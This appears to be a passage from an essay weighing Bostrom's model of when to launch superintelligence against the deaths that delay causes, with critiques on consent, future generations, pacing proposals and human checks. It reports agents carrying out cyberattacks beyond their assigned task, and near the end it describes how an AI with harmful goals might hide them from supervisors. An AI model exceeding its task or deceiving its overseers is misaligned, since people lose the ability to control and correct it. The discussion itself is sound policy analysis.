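The delays in the third column are longest when research moves at a moderate pace. When research is very slow, waiting isn't worthwhile, because people die in the meantime and the launch hardly becomes safer. The exception is a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone and that research can't make safer. Under the model, such a launch should never go ahead. When research is very fast, most of the danger is gone within a year or two.

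If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, launch in the model comes when the risk of killing everyone is 32 per cent. Waiting another year would reduce that risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about two thirds of them would have survived the launch. The expected loss from waiting, about 1.7 per cent of people, is therefore slightly larger than the gain.

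Other assumptions change the best delay. Someone who values each future year 3 per cent less than the one before should wait about 15 years instead of 9, because the distant centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to about 6 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. They would make the easiest discoveries within weeks or months, and progress would slow after a year or so. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests during the pause are informative, the launch date should depend on the results, with developers launching early if the system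 keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

He limits these conclusions to the interests of people now alive, and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less cautious countries or into military programmes, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make the eventual advance more sudden.

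### What a year's delay would cost

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. A year's delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence would have prevented every one, and even Bostrom doesn't assume this. If 8 billion people had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, nearly 6 million would still die each year. Less capable AI and ordinary medicine will also prevent some of the 62 million deaths, and delaying superintelligence need not delay either. So 62 million is an upper bound on the deaths a year's delay would cause, unless the delay also exposed people to a war or an epidemic that superintelligence would have averted.

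The number of deaths a delay would cause also depends on how soon the benefits would arrive. Suppose superintelligence would halve the number of deaths, but only ten years after its launch, once companies had tested the treatments and built the factories. Someone who dies this year would lose nothing from a one-year delay. The 31 million people who would lose their lives to it would die in the eleventh year, and there would be fewer of them if medicine had improved by then for other reasons.

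Even 62 million is less than 0.8 per cent of the people now alive. If a year's delay lowered the risk of universal death by more than about 0.8 percentage points, it would prevent more of their deaths than it caused. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look worse than it is because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. The average person may well have 40 years left, as that rate implies, but most people die towards the end of those years. With today's death rate and a 5 per cent yearly fall in risk, the model's best launch point is when the risk reaches about 12 per cent, rather than 32 per cent. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best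 launch point lies somewhere between those two levels.

### Who gains and who has agreed

An average also may not show conflicts between people. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. By Bostrom's first formula, a woman with 5 years left would gain from a launch if the risk of killing everyone was below 80 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if it was below 22 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

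Readers who discussed the paper online questioned whether everyone would share the gains. If only one person in ten received the treatment that gives 1,400 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. The other nine in ten would face the same risk and gain nothing. The formula also treats death as the worst outcome, but a few people who controlled a superintelligence could leave everyone else alive and permanently under their power.

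Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 per cent of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. It would differ morally from a risky launch if somebody chose the victims and killed them deliberately. But anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. A launch can therefore raise life expectancy and still be unacceptable.

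The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström doesn't require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. This would be fairer than letting one company decide, though a majority of healthy people could make the dying wait, or a majority of the old could endanger the young.

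Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that they wouldn't answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Bostrom could reply that they had misunderstood their interests, but Häggström considers it paternalism to impose such a gamble on people for their own good.

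Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom's restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only exploring one moral view. That is a little unfair, since the restriction is in the paper's subtitle and Bostrom states it repeatedly. But the paper also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it fits only if future generations don't count. Bostrom does consider that people care about their relatives, but he thinks the effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström objects that this still leaves out people who haven't been born, whom he and many others care about.

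### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom (2003) had reached a very different result in *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if people could eventually settle the galaxies around ours, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a million-year delay would lose only a small part of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, increasing the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years.

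On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by just one in a billion. Someone who counts only people now alive needs a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points, roughly eight million times as much. The answer therefore depends more on how much possible future people matter than on anything in the timing model. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, when he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed. The 2026 paper works out that case without retracting the earlier argument.

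Many people will find both positions too extreme. If possible people count equally, there are so many of them that the 62 million who die each year hardly affect the decision. If they don't count at all, the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. Even a moderate concern for future generations can lengthen the recommended delay considerably. In the model where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, someone willing to give up a tenth of her own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations could wait about 22 years instead of 9. The longer wait would halve the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent.

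### A slowdown of a year or two

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He has therefore not overlooked the people who will die during a slowdown, contrary to what the charge of omission bias would suggest. He thinks the reduction in risk is worth the delay.

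The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's estimate that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. By the earlier calculation, a two-year delay would lead to at most 124 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk of universal death by about 1.6 percentage points to save more people now alive than would die because of it. Amodei doesn't give a figure for the reduction, but if it is as large as he suggests and the starting risk is at least 10 per cent, it would easily exceed 1.6 points.

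One of his reasons was that AI had begun to help build its successors. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. The incident also raises a problem for Bostrom's plan to hurry first and pause just before deployment, because a sufficiently capable system might do damage while researchers were still testing it.

Other people who want a slowdown think Amodei asks for far too little. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short this was. Even over six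 generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car, not just slow down. Bostrom would say that the passengers are dying and need to reach a hospital. That is a reason to keep moving, but it is a poor reason to drive over the edge.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced international ban could become permanent, since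 there would be nowhere left to continue development. But he thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that the data centres were idle.

### Never, later, or with people able to intervene

People in this debate conflate three demands: that nobody should ever build superintelligence, that developers should build it later, and that they should build it only if people can intervene in what it does. Critics often cite the deaths from one of these policies as an argument against another.

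Bostrom's first model addresses only the demand never to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring very long lives, giving it up forever means a huge loss for people now alive, even if building it is very risky. *Astronomical Waste* doesn't support a permanent ban either, because superintelligence can't help humanity settle the galaxies if it is never built. A delay of centuries would be a small loss by comparison. Few people in this debate want a permanent ban. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom.

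The timing model and the figure of 62 million deaths a year bear on the demand to build superintelligence later. They support a delay as long as each year of it reduces the risk enough, which is the option value of waiting on a larger scale. They count against a pause during which nobody makes the technology safer. Neither supports Andreessen's claim that every slowdown causes more deaths than it prevents.

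The third demand is for a human check, which none of these calculations includes. A company could launch a superintelligence tomorrow under human supervision, or wait 20 years and launch it without any. Amodei's proposals combine delay with checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles from the November essay, including a speed limit, which would cause delay, and outside evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. The Indian Express describes the evaluators' job as verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. Reviewing a company's work in this way is different from being able to stop the machine.

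A human check on a superintelligence could also lead to deaths, and the number would depend on the check's design. If people had to approve every new treatment, and this delayed all the benefits by a month, there would be a one-time loss of at most about 5 million lives. If the check instead permanently prevented 1 per cent of the benefits, up to 620,000 lives would be lost each year, and the total would pass 5 million in the ninth year. A check that lowered the risk of universal death by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people now alive, and the permanent loss would take about 130 years to cause that many deaths.

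This comparison assumes that the check works. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people who were worse than the AI at a task tended to make its results worse when they worked with it, and people would by definition be worse than a superintelligence at almost everything. Häggström adds that an AI with harmful goals might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals and its intelligence. Supervisors who saw only what such a system let them see could approve everything it did without protecting anyone. Until researchers find a check that works on such a system, demanding that people be able to intervene in a superintelligence means demanding that it be built later.
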